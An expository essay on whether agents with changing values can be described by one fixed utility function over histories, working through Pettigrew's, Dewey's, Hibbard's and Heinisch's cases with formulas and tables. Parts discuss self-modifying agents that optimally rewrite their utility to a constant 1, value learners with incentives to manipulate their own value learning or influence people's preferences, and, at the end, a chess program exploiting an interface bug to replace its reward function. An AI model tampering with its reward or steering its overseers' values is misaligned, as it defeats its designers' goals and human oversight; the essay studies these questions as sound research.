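# Evolving utility functions and fixed utility functions over histories

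## Histories, utility functions and values that change

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and philosophers use these functions to describe rational choice, in which an agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. In the standard theory, each agent has one utility function that never changes. But people's values do change, sometimes as a foreseeable result of the choice they are making. The same situation arises with artificial agents that learn what to value as they go along or can rewrite their own goals. Do agents whose values change need a new kind of description, or is one fixed utility function enough if it scores whole courses of events, including the changes in the agent's values?

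In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, should he live that long, if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now, but at ninety he probably won't. We can describe Erik with two utility functions, one for now and one for old age, or with a single function that assigns high utility to thrills at thirty and low utility to thrills at ninety. The dispute is about whether the single function leaves anything out.

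### How an agent looks ahead

The formal setting comes from general reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of agents that learn to act in environments they do not know in advance. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which, at each step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$ from a finite set and the environment then returns an observation $o_t$ from another finite set. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) uses the word "agent" broadly, applying it to people, animals and even plants as well as to machines.

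A history is the sequence of actions and observations through step $t$, $h_t = a_1 o_1 \dots a_t o_t$. A complete history runs to the end of the interaction, so it is $h_T$ if the interaction stops at step $T$ and infinite if it never stops. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action after every history. The agent's belief $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability it assigns to observation $o$ if it takes action $a$ after history $h$.

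A policy takes the whole history as its input, so it can stay fixed while the agent's behaviour changes a great deal. Everitt and colleagues make this point about SARSA and Q-learning, two standard learning algorithms. A program running either one will respond differently to the same situation after more experience, but it follows a single policy throughout because that experience is part of the history. The argument that one fixed utility function is enough relies on similar reasoning about values.

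Hibbard attaches utilities to histories rather than to states of the world because the agent's only information about an outcome is its sequence of actions and observations. Histories are therefore the most general thing it could score. He also explains that no rule of rationality limits which numbers the histories may receive. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences among gambles fit some utility function exactly when they satisfy four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). If someone starts by assigning a number to each history and then ranks gambles by their expected number, the resulting preferences satisfy these conditions automatically.

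Expected utility is simple arithmetic. Suppose Erik thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. He scores a dry walk without an umbrella at 1, getting soaked at 0, and a walk with an umbrella at 0.8 whatever the weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is less than 0.8, so he should take it.

When one choice leads to another, the agent has to repeat this calculation along every branch. Hibbard writes the procedure as a pair of equations, where $V(h)$ is the value of having reached history $h$ and $Q(h,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there:

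$$V(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_a Q(h,a)$$

$$Q(h,a) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, V(hao)$$

The value of a history is the utility of the present step plus the value of the best next action. An action's value, $Q(h,a)$, is an average over the observations that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest $Q(h,a)$. Hibbard compares this to a giant game of chess in which the agent considers its own possible moves and the environment's possible replies.

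The term $\max_a$ in the first equation means that the agent expects to choose its next action by the same function $u$ it uses now. That expectation may be false if the agent's values are going to change.

The equations also build in a particular kind of utility, one that arrives step by step. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives several examples. A reinforcement learner's utility at each step is the reward it has just received, while a goal-seeking agent's utility is 1 at the step when it reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. The alternative is to give a single number $U$ to the complete history. A stream of step utilities always yields such a number, by discounting and adding:

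$$U(h_\infty) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} u(h_k)$$

The translation in the other direction works only some of the time. If the interaction has a last step, we can turn any $U$ into step utilities by putting the whole score on that step, scaled up to cancel the discount. Everitt and colleagues show that without a last step, a discounted sum must give nearly the same utility to two infinite histories that agree for a long time, because all the steps on which they differ carry tiny weights. No discounted sum can therefore reproduce a utility function that gives 1 to any history in which the agent eventually visits Rome and 0 to all others, because the difference between going and never going is still 1 however long the agent has put off the trip.

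The difference does confuse people who work on this subject. In the discussion beneath Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions*, an essay on agents whose utility function may change, two participants disagreed about whether a proposed agent was new or only a rewriting of one of Heinisch's. This was partly because one of them used $u_k$ for the utility of a single step and the other used it for the utility of the entire sequence.

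### The standpoint and the history it judges

To write down changing values, one needs to keep track of two histories at once. An evolving value scheme is a rule that assigns to each history the utility function the agent holds after it. Write it as

$$u(g; h)$$

where $g$ is the standpoint, the history after which the agent holds the utility function in question, and $h$ is the history being judged. With $g$ as Erik's life up to thirty and $h$ as a life that includes the theme park at ninety, $u(g;h)$ is high. Change $g$ to his life up to ninety, keep $h$ the same, and the number drops. An agent whose values never change is the special case in which $g$ makes no difference.

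Hibbard's 2015 book defines a utility function that takes two histories. The first is the history from which the agent learned its model of the world, and the second is the history the agent is evaluating. The same possible future can therefore get a different score once the agent has learned more.

A change of standpoint is different from a change in what happens to be enjoyable. A function $W(h)$, which lacks the first slot of $u(g;h)$, can still assign less value to a tenth ice cream than to the first, since the judged history records the other nine. It can also assign less value to thrills in old age. But on its face, it cannot assign two different values to the same history. The dispute is about whether some such $W$ can replace $u$ without loss.

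The answer depends partly on which standpoint the agent plans from, and Heinisch describes three. She pictures the agent's utility function as displayed on a screen, which may show different goals at different times. In the formulas below, the agent has reached history $h_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible futures, given the agent's belief and the plan it is considering.

**Present valuation** judges every future history by the utility function the agent holds now:

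$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k>t} \gamma^{k-t-1}\, u(h_t; h_k)\right]$$

Hibbard gives an everyday example of this. A man holding a syringe of an addictive drug foresees that as an addict he would neglect his health, family, friends and work. He rejects the drug because he cares about those things now, without considering how content he might be as an addict.

**Running valuation** judges each future step by the utility function the agent will hold at that step, and adds up the results:

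$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k>t} \gamma^{k-t-1}\, u(h_k; h_k)\right]$$

**Hindsight valuation** judges each complete history by the utility function the agent holds at its end. Here $U(g;h_T)$ is the score of a complete history from standpoint $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(h_T; h_T)\,\right]$$

The three valuations give different answers when Erik must decide separately whether to go to the theme park next weekend and whether to book a trip there for his ninetieth year. Suppose that cost doesn't matter and that at ninety he will look back on all thrill-seeking, including his own, as a waste of a life. Under present valuation he should take both trips, because his current taste determines the value of both. Under running valuation he should go next weekend, when he will enjoy it, and decline the later trip. Under hindsight valuation he should decline both.

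Running valuation also only makes sense if utility arrives in steps, whereas the other two formulas work just as well with one number for a complete history. Hindsight valuation can change the score of what has already happened, since a choice today may alter the function eventually used to evaluate last year. Unlike present valuation, running and hindsight valuation compare numbers from different utility functions, so it matters whether 0.8 for the young Erik means as much as 0.8 for the old one. Pettigrew gives a chapter to whether such comparisons between a person's different selves are possible.

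The list is not exhaustive. Heinisch notes that mixtures are possible, and Pettigrew's solution is a weighted average of a person's past, present and future values. A valuation also doesn't determine how the agent predicts its own later choices. Everitt and colleagues describe two agents that both use present valuation, one that expects to keep following its current policy and one that correctly predicts the policy it will follow.

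The running and hindsight formulas use the same history in both slots, unlike the present formula. A good deal of the disagreement is about how much this difference implies.

### What "adds nothing" could mean

The claim that changing values add nothing to a fixed utility function on histories could mean at least three things, some stronger than others. Another of Pettigrew's cases shows how they differ. Fernando can sign a binding agreement under which his pension scheme will give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He would like that now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

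Suppose that Fernando goes by his present values at each moment and foresees the change. He signs, because otherwise the money will go to the children. Had he not signed, he would have given it to them on retirement. Now try to describe him with a fixed function $W$ on complete histories:

| Complete history | $W$ |
|---|---|
| Signs, and the money goes to charity | 2 |
| Does not sign, and gives the money to his children | 1 |
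| Does not sign, and gives the money to charity anyway | 0 |

An agent that maximises $W$ signs, and if it somehow has not signed, it gives the money to the children. It therefore acts as Fernando does after every history in which he has a choice. So the weakest claim, that a fixed function yields the **same actions** as the evolving scheme, is true here.

The stronger claim that the fixed function yields the **same preferences at every time** is false. For it to be true, $W$ would have to rank the possible futures as Fernando does at each time, including futures he has no power to bring about. Before he retires, Fernando prefers an unsigned future in which the money goes to charity to an unsigned future in which it goes to his children, but $W$ ranks these two the other way round. Swapping their numbers would make $W$ wrong about his preferences after he retires. No fixed function can match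 his preferences at both times, because it ranks the two histories in only one order and his own ranking of them changes.

The remaining claim, that the fixed function explains or predicts equally well, is harder to make exact because it depends on what one wants to explain and what one already knew. The numbers in the table came from a description of what Fernando would do. They imply nothing about other cases, such as whether he would pay a lawyer to get him out of the agreement on the day he retires. "He cares about charity now and will care more about his children later" does suggest an answer. A defender of fixed functions can reply that a richer $W$, with entries for lawyers, would cover that case too. But the defender must then say where the extra entries came from, and whether anyone could have written them down without first thinking about how Fernando's values change.

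The literature contains three views. The first is that talk of changing values is only notation. *Value learners and wireheading*, an essay on agents that learn their values from experience, says that making the utility function change with the history "just gives you back a utility function". Opponents reply that this rewriting fails for an agent that judges the future by the values it holds now. A third, more sceptical view is that we can infer very little either way from the existence of a suitable fixed function, because one can construct such a function for any behaviour.

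## The argument that one fixed function is enough

The clearest case for treating changing values as a matter of notation comes from *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011). Dewey worried that reinforcement learning produces agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which doesn't match what people want. He proposed agents that don't know the right utility function at first but learn about it over time. Their designers would only have to specify what counts as evidence about it.

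### Dewey's pool of utility functions

Such an agent has what Dewey calls "a pool of possible utility functions", in a passage that LessWrong's *value learning* entry reproduces. It also has a rule $P(u \mid h)$, which gives the probability that $u$ is the right function after history $h$. The agent scores a history by averaging over the pool:

$$\sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

In this formula, the agent scores the history $h$ and also uses it to set the weight of each utility function. *Value learners and wireheading* explains why with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. One function in the drone's pool gives 1 for a delivery to the home and another gives 1 for a delivery to the workplace, each with an initial probability of 0.5. The drone can find out where the customer is, but doing so reduces its utility by a small amount, say 0.05.

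Dewey's agent judges each possible future by the weights it would have in that future. If the drone asks and learns that the customer is at home, the home function has probability 1, so a delivery there scores 1. Asking is therefore worth 0.95, and guessing is worth 0.5. If the drone instead judged every outcome by its starting weights, a delivery to either address would score 0.5 whether or not it had asked, so asking would only lose it 0.05.

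### Hibbard's observation

The drone seems to change its values when it gets the answer. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard gives Dewey's average a name,

$$u'(h) = \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

and observes that $u'$ is "itself a utility function". Once we pick a history, every term on the right is a number, so the sum is a number too. If the functions in the pool all give values between 0 and 1, so does $u'$, because it is a weighted average of them. An agent with $u'$ as its only utility function would make the same choices as Dewey's agent.

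For example, suppose a machine hears its owner say either "red" or "blue" and then makes a mug in one of those colours. Its pool has two functions. $u_R$ gives 1 for making a red mug and 0 otherwise, and $u_B$ gives 1 for making a blue mug and 0 otherwise. The probability of $u_R$ is 0.9 after "red" and 0.2 after "blue".

| Word heard | Mug made | Calculation | $u'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | red | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.9 |
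| "red" | blue | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 |
| "blue" | red | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.2 |
| "blue" | blue | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |

A machine that maximises $u'$ makes red mugs after "red" and blue mugs after "blue". All four numbers were in the table before anyone spoke, so $u'$ doesn't change when the machine hears the word, although we could say that the machine's values do. Similarly, a tax schedule with different rates for different incomes doesn't change when someone gets a raise and starts paying a different rate.

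The fixed function also gives the machine a reason to listen to its owner. If the two words are equally likely, a machine that acts on the word has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. If it ignored the word, it could expect only 0.55 from always making red mugs or 0.45 from always making blue ones. However, the machine does better after "red" than after "blue", so it would rather hear "red". *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses agents that manipulate their own value learning for reasons like this.

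### The general construction

Hibbard's observation doesn't depend on probabilities. Recall that an evolving value scheme $u(g;h)$ gives the score of history $h$ from standpoint $g$. The mug-making machine has such a scheme, in which the standpoint supplies the weights:

$$u(g;h) = P(u_R \mid g)\, u_R(h) + P(u_B \mid g)\, u_B(h)$$

Since the weights depend only on the word, we can write out the scheme with one row for each word the machine might have heard:

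| Standpoint | "red", red mug | "red", blue mug | "blue", red mug | "blue", blue mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard "red" | **0.9** | **0.1** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Has heard "blue" | 0.2 | 0.8 | **0.2** | **0.8** |

Dewey's agent uses only the numbers in bold. It never scores a history in which the owner says "blue" with the weights it would have had if the owner had said "red". A utility function only has to assign one score to each history, and the bold numbers do this because each column has exactly one.

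The same step works for any scheme in which the history being judged also determines the judge. We define

$$U(h) = u(h;h)$$

and $U$ is a fixed function of $h$, however much $u(g;h)$ varies with $g$. Hindsight valuation is the case in which $h$ is a complete history. An agent that will judge its whole life by the values it ends up with is maximising a function that was there from the start.

Running valuation needs one more line, because its standpoint moves with each step. A complete history determines all the shorter histories $h_1, h_2, \dots$ that lead up to it, so it also determines every term of

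$$U(h_\infty) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1}\, u(h_k;h_k)$$

This sum ranks an agent's options correctly at every step. After step $t$, the first $t$ terms are in the past, so they are the same for every option. The remaining terms sum to the running valuation from step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, which is positive and so doesn't change the ranking. An agent that uses running valuation is therefore dynamically consistent, meaning that if a plan is best now, it will still be best when the time comes to carry it out.

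Everitt and colleagues describe a "hedonistic" agent that tests this construction. With each action, the agent does something in the world and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It scores each step by the function it has just chosen and adds up the discounted scores. Its utility function may change with every action, but its history includes all of these choices, so one fixed rule can give the same scores by applying the function named in the latest action to what has happened in the world so far.

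Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for this agent to choose a function that gives 1 to everything. An agent following the unchanging rule would do the same, since the rule also gives 1 to every step after that choice. The construction preserves an agent's behaviour whether that behaviour is good or bad.

A similar reduction appears in work on AI systems that serve people whose preferences change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function depends on a state of mind that the AI can influence. They note that choosing a single utility function over whole courses of events turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, the textbook model of sequential choice in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. The states may need to include the history. One objective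 they consider scores each step by the person's state of mind at that step, which is running valuation.

But Carroll and colleagues also point out that adding the person's state of mind to the description of the world doesn't settle which of the person's reward functions to judge by. Someone has to make that choice before the problem can be reduced to one fixed function.

### What the argument proves

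If an agent ranks its plans by the expected value of $u(h;h)$ over complete histories, or by the expected discounted sum of $u(h_k;h_k)$, then there is one fixed function on complete histories that, combined with the same beliefs, ranks those plans the same way at every time. This function matches both the agent's actions and the preferences it uses in planning. The fixed function for Fernando, who wants to bind his retired self to give to charity, matched only his actions.

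The most important premise is that the agent judges each history from the standpoint of that same history. Before he retires, Fernando instead judges his retirement by what he cares about at that point, so the construction doesn't apply to him.

The argument also requires that the history determine the agent's utility function. Heinisch considers an accident that rewrites the part of an agent's memory containing its utility function. If the accident left no trace in the agent's actions or observations, two agents could have identical histories but different utility functions. The history would then not determine a single number for $u(h;h)$.

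Another premise is that the rule assigning values to histories stays fixed. This premise is weaker than it looks, though it may seem to assume the argument's conclusion. Suppose the owner of the mug-making machine starts using "red" sarcastically, and after ten sarcastic remarks the machine adopts a new rule, $P_2$, for interpreting the word. What the machine has heard determines when it switches, so "use $P$ until the tenth sarcastic remark and $P_2$ after that" is itself a single rule on histories. We can treat later revisions the same way, as long as the history always determines which rule applies.

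Dewey's average also requires the functions in the pool to share a scale. Multiplying $u_B$ by 10 doesn't change the behaviour of an agent whose only utility function is $u_B$, because it still prefers blue mugs to red ones. But for the machine with both functions, the score of a blue mug after "red" rises from 0.1 to 1, above the 0.9 for a red mug, so the machine makes blue mugs whatever its owner says. This is a problem for anyone designing such a pool, but it isn't an objection to Hibbard's observation, because $u'$ matches the pool's behaviour on either scale.

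The proof does not assume that $P$ responds to evidence. If the machine could see the moon, its weights could depend on the phase of the moon and $u'$ would still be a utility function. The construction therefore treats an agent that is learning what its owner wants the same way as an agent whose values are drifting for no good reason. A defender of fixed functions can accept this, because the claim was only that both agents fit the standard theory. Telling which agent is learning requires examining $P$.

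### Hibbard's proviso

Hibbard didn't conclude that designers should stop using evolving utility functions. He says that $u'$ would do just as well as the pool if there is no "specific mechanism" behind the probabilities $P(u \mid h)$. The algebra holds without this condition, since $u'$ exists whether or not there is a mechanism behind the probabilities. A natural reading is that the condition is about what a designer gains by writing down the pool.

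If $P$ is just a list of numbers, the designer could list the values of $u'$ instead and lose nothing. A pool that contains only $u'$, with probability 1, produces the same four numbers as the pool containing $u_R$ and $u_B$.

A mechanism is a procedure for working out the agent's values from its history, and it is necessary when histories are long. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are $4^{50}$ histories of fifty steps, or about $10^{30}$. No one could write out $u'$ for all of them, so a designer would have to write down the pool and the rule $P$ and let the agent compute $u'$ as needed. Someone who insists that the agent has one fixed utility function still needs the pool to specify that function.

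Hibbard's own designs have mechanisms of this kind. His function for human values, which takes three histories as arguments, changes as the agent's model of the world improves and as humanity changes. He doubts that it would ever stop changing, because the universe has far too many possible states for an agent to learn a perfect model of it. He also suggests that an agent's values might change as it matures. For its first $M$ steps, it could have the utility function $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the probability it assigns to a history, so that it seeks surprises and learns from them. After that, it would pursue the goals its designers intended. For these reasons, he calls evolving utility functions "a natural part of agent definitions".

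We can write the maturing agent's values as one function, with one clause for the first $M$ steps and another for the rest. But an agent that maximises the sum of this function's values over all steps will prepare for the later goals while it is still exploring. If the designers want it to care only about surprises until step $M$, they need an agent that does not maximise this sum.

Hibbard has in mind changes that designers build in. He proves that an agent that can choose its next policy will keep its current one, assuming it has unlimited computing power and only switches to strictly better policies. A better replacement would have to take a better action after some later history, but the original policy already takes the best action after every history. He concludes that the agent won't choose to change its utility function either.

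### What the fixed function gains

If the construction applies, we don't need a separate theory of value change. Expected utility theory and the usual method of working backwards from possible futures both cover the agent. Questions about how the agent's values will develop become questions about which histories are likely and how much utility the function assigns them. Some economists similarly explain changes in what people buy by changes in their circumstances, while holding their tastes fixed.

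The standard theory has also become more general. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. It originally maximised a sum of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to any continuous utility function on histories and proves that an optimal policy exists. A utility function is continuous if histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. The all-or-nothing function about visiting Rome does not meet this condition.

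They also give an example of what can go wrong without it. An agent can claim a single prize at any step $t$, and the prize is then worth $1 - 1/t$. Waiting one more step always makes the prize bigger, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is best.

Running valuation is a discounted sum, so it meets the continuity condition whenever the step utilities are bounded. But hindsight valuation has no final values to judge by if the interaction never ends and the agent's values keep alternating. Interactions that end can also raise a problem. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of history, which researchers sometimes interpret as a chance that the agent will die. Wyeth and Hutter explain that, on this interpretation, the utility function has to score histories that stop early as well as those that go on forever.

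These results concern ideal agents, and the advantages are harder to keep when an agent has to approximate. No real agent can examine every complete history, so a designer might have it look only $N$ steps ahead. *Value learners and wireheading* points out that the agent would then want its next self to look only $N-1$ steps ahead, so that both planned for the same end point.

In the discussion below that essay, one participant imagines a hedonist who only ever cares about the next three years, so the years he cares about change as time passes. He plans to borrow money that he won't have to repay until the three years are up, and to spend it on pleasure. Then he realises that in two years he will be looking three years ahead again, and will be too worried about the debt to enjoy himself. His best plan now includes a way to stop his future self from worrying.

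## The reply that it matters when the judging is done

The hedonist with the three-year horizon is planning to stop his later self from acting on different preferences. An agent that maximises one fixed function on histories never has to do this, because its later self will rank the remaining options exactly as it ranks them now.

The reply to the fixed-function argument is that some agents use present valuation, meaning they judge the future by the values they hold now. The rule $U(h) = u(h;h)$ does not describe these agents.

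Suppose the mug-making machine uses present valuation. Before its owner speaks, it thinks that "red" and "blue" are equally likely, so its probability for $u_R$ is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. It therefore scores every red mug at 0.55 and every blue mug at 0.45, even in futures where the owner says "blue". Once the owner has said "blue", the scores are different:

| Standpoint | "blue", red mug | "blue", blue mug |
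|---|---|---|
| Before the owner speaks | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Has heard "blue" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each column now has two numbers. Dewey's agent used only the bottom row. The present valuer plans with the top row and acts with the bottom row. The two rows rank the mugs in opposite orders, so a single function can't be used for both planning and acting.

### Four agents

In Heinisch's essay, Agent 1 uses present valuation and plans as if its goals will never change, which makes it a naive agent. Agent 2 uses running valuation, and Agent 3 uses hindsight valuation.

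She tests them with the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. The agent can have maximal utility from now on if it agrees to become a Simpleton, which takes the same default action at every later step. Agent 3 accepts because its final utility function will assign maximal utility to every history. Agent 2 accepts if it gains more at later steps than it loses at the present one. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.6 per step if it declines, out of a maximum of 1, and its discount factor is 0.9. Accepting adds 0.4 to every later step, a discounted gain of 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.6. It can lose at most 0.6 at the present step, so it accepts. If there were only one later step, the gain would be 0.36 and the agent might refuse.

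Agent 1 doesn't foresee that its choices will change, so it expects to carry on as usual under either option. As Heinisch explains, it prefers one option only if its utility function happens to refer to the part of memory that stores the function.

Heinisch rejects Agent 3 because it will take any bargain of this kind, and Agent 1 because it prepares for opportunities it predictably won't take. That leaves Agent 2, and she invited readers to point out its flaws. One reader proposed a fourth agent instead. Agent 4 judges the future by its current utility function but correctly predicts that it will choose later actions by the utility functions it has then. It refuses the gambit because a Simpleton would be bad at getting what Agent 4 wants now.

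The reader described Agent 4 as a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, using game theory with each other. This departs from the standard theory, in which a single agent works backwards from possible futures and assumes that it will always pick what it now considers best. Agent 4 has to work out what each later agent will do and then choose its best response. *Who Are I* (2021), a survey of research on inconsistent preferences, describes the result as an equilibrium among a person's selves.

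Everitt and colleagues arrived at almost the same agents by studying machines that can rewrite themselves. In their model, an agent can choose either its next utility function or its next policy. Utilities and beliefs depend only on what happens in the world, so no utility function rewards or punishes the agent for changing itself.

Suppose the agent has reached $h_t$ and is considering a policy. Let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}$ be the average over futures in which that policy chooses every later action. Let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{then}}$ be the average over futures in which the agent chooses each later action with whatever policy it has given itself by then. In the notation used so far, the three value functions are:

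$$V_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\left[\sum_{k>t} \gamma^{k-t-1}\, u(h_k;h_k)\right]$$

$$V_{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\left[\sum_{k>t} \gamma^{k-t-1}\, u(h_t;h_k)\right]$$

$$V_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{then}}\left[\sum_{k>t} \gamma^{k-t-1}\, u(h_t;h_k)\right]$$

The hedonistic agent is Heinisch's Agent 2, the ignorant agent is Agent 1, and the realistic agent is Agent 4. Agent 3 has no counterpart in the paper by Everitt and colleagues.

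| Agent | Function that judges a future step | Policy it expects to act later | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic (Agent 2) | The one it will hold then | Either | Seeks change |
| Ignorant (Agent 1) | The one it holds now | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic (Agent 4) | The one it holds now | Its future policy | Avoids change |

The ignorant and realistic formulas differ only in the average. The agents want the same things but predict their own later actions differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same separation, treating the function that judges the future as part of the agent's utilities and the policy that will act later as part of how the agent predicts outcomes.

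### A change between two choices

Another comment on Heinisch's essay gives a small example where these agents behave differently. An agent sends one letter, A or B, and later sends a second. Its utility depends on the whole sequence. Between the two choices, a program rewrites the utilities in the agent's memory, and the agent can predict this.

| Letters sent | Utility before the change | Utility after the change |
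|---|---|---|
| AA | 10 | −1 |
| AB | −1 | 10 |
| BA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 1 | 1 |

When the agent sends the second letter, it will choose B whatever it sent first. After A, it will prefer 10 to −1, and after B, it will prefer 1 to 0.

The naive agent plans to send A twice, for a utility of 10. After it sends the first A, its utilities change, so it sends B. It ends with AB, the worst of the four outcomes under the utility function it planned with.

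The hindsight agent also ends with AB, but on purpose, because it knows it will judge the sequence at the end by the second set of utilities, in which AB is worth 10.

The sophisticated agent judges by the first set and predicts its own second choice. It sees that A will lead to AB, worth −1, and that B will lead to BB, worth 1, so it sends B twice.

An agent that can bind itself at the start sends A, commits to sending A again and gets 10.

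The commenter asked whether Agent 1, built on AIXI, would be clever enough to send B first. The reply was that it probably wouldn't, because AIXI does not treat itself as part of its environment and so has no good way to predict its own later actions.

Running valuation gives no separate result here because the utilities belong to whole sequences. If we assign each sequence's entire utility to its last step, running valuation gives the same result as hindsight valuation.

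The naive and hindsight agents send the same letters, so someone who saw only the letters could describe both with the second column of utilities. But at the start, the naive agent wants its later self to send A and the hindsight agent wants it to send B.

We can also find a fixed function that fits the sophisticated agent's actions, for example one that gives 2 to BB, 1 to AB and 0 to the rest. But this function ranks BB above a coin toss between AA and AB, which is worth only 0.5 by it, while the agent prefers the toss to BB both before and after the change. The toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5 by the agent's first set of utilities and also 4.5 by the second, and BB is worth only 1 by either.

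No fixed function that makes the agent send B twice can agree with this preference. If such a function scored the toss above BB, it would have to score AA or AB above BB too, since the toss can't be worth more than the better of its two outcomes. An agent that maximised the function would then send that sequence instead of BB. The sophisticated agent can't, because its later self won't cooperate after the first A. The same problem is familiar from games between players who can't make binding agreements.

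If the agent can bind itself, a fixed function may have to distinguish bound histories from unbound ones. If the agent binds itself to AA when it can, but sends B after an unbound A, then a fixed function has to score a bound AA above BB and an unbound AA below AB. Scores of 3 for a bound AA, 2 for BB, 1 for AB and 0 for the rest would work. The agent never cares whether it was bound, though, only which letters it sends. The function makes the extra distinction to account for the agent's changing values.

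### When one function gives the same preferences throughout

Erik can change his utility function without changing his preferences, for example by doubling all his utilities or adding 3 to each of them. A change that multiplies every utility by a positive number and then adds a constant is called a positive affine transformation, and it leaves preferences the same.

These are also the only harmless changes, given von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Of his three possible walks, Erik likes a dry walk without an umbrella best, the umbrella walk second and getting soaked least. Suppose he is indifferent between the umbrella walk and a gamble with an 80% chance of staying dry without an umbrella and a 20% chance of getting soaked. Any utility function for his preferences must then put the umbrella walk 80% of the way up from "soaked" to "dry". We can choose any numbers for "soaked" and "dry",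 as long as "dry" gets the higher one, but those two numbers determine the number for the umbrella walk.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this uniqueness to relate an agent's utilities at one step to its utilities at the next. The same reasoning gives a condition on whole histories.

Let $U_0$ be the function the agent uses to rank complete histories at the start, and let $U_h$ be the function it uses to rank the continuations of $h$ once it has reached $h$. Under present valuation, $U_h$ is the utility function the agent holds at $h$. Assume that at each of these times the agent ranks every lottery over the continuations, and that its rankings satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

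Now suppose that a fixed function $W$ gives the agent's preferences at every time. At the start, $W$ and $U_0$ rank all lotteries the same way, so $W$ is a positive affine transformation of $U_0$. After $h$, $W$ and $U_h$ rank all lotteries over the continuations of $h$ the same way, so on those continuations $W$ is a positive affine transformation of $U_h$ too. Putting these facts together, there must be a constant $a_h$ and a positive number $b_h$ such that

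$$U_h(g) = a_h + b_h\, U_0(g)$$

for every complete history $g$ that continues $h$. The two numbers may differ from one $h$ to another, but each $h$ has a single pair for all of its continuations. Conversely, if the equation holds after every history, then $U_0$ gives the right preferences throughout and can serve as $W$.

In the example with the letters, the equation holds after B, where the utilities don't change. After A, the only fit is $U_h = 9 - U_0$, since 9 − 10 = −1 and 9 − (−1) = 10, so $b_h = -1$. The agent's preferences have reversed, so no fixed function will work.

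Running valuation always meets the condition, because the steps already past supply a constant and the discount supplies a positive multiplier.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) derives a more general version for agents whose preferences about the future don't depend on how they reached their current state. The value of a course of events is a reward for its first transition plus a positive multiple of the value of what follows. The multiplier can vary between transitions, so these agents need not discount the future at a constant rate.

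The assumption about lotteries is essential. Suppose at breakfast Erik scores the umbrella walk at 0.8, but by the time he reaches the door he is sick of carrying umbrellas and scores it at 0.6. He still ranks the three outcomes in the same order. But with a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7, so he plans at breakfast to take it and then leaves it behind.

If Erik always knew the weather in advance, we could ignore this change, because any function that increases with his utilities puts sure outcomes in the right order. But as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out, after an increasing transformation that isn't affine, we can no longer value a gamble by averaging over its outcomes.

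A defender of fixed functions can object that nobody will ever face most of these lotteries, so the fixed function need not match the agent's preferences among them. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what the agent will do in a particular environment. But the defender then gives up the claim that the function represents the agent's preferences, and claims something closer to a match in actions. If only actions matter, even a function built directly from the agent's policy is enough.

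Another defence is to call the present valuer irrational. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* takes dynamic consistency as an axiom but acknowledges that it is controversial. Fernando violates it without making any mistake about the facts or holding contradictory preferences at any one time. It isn't clear what he should do differently, other than give up his values.

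Dynamic consistency doesn't always require preferences to stay fixed, either. The economist Mark Machina described people who don't maximise expected utility but stay consistent by adjusting their preferences as events unfold. *Who Are I* gives a similar example from finance. Some investors weigh their average return against its variance (how much returns spread out). This can make them abandon their plans, but they become consistent if the weight they give to variance changes over time in the right way.

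### Agents that control their own values

The affine condition is a problem only if the agent's values change. When the agent decides whether they change, the result depends on how it looks ahead. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that submits moves as text and receives a reward between 0 and 1, based on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designers want the program to look for good moves, but it finds a bug in the interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

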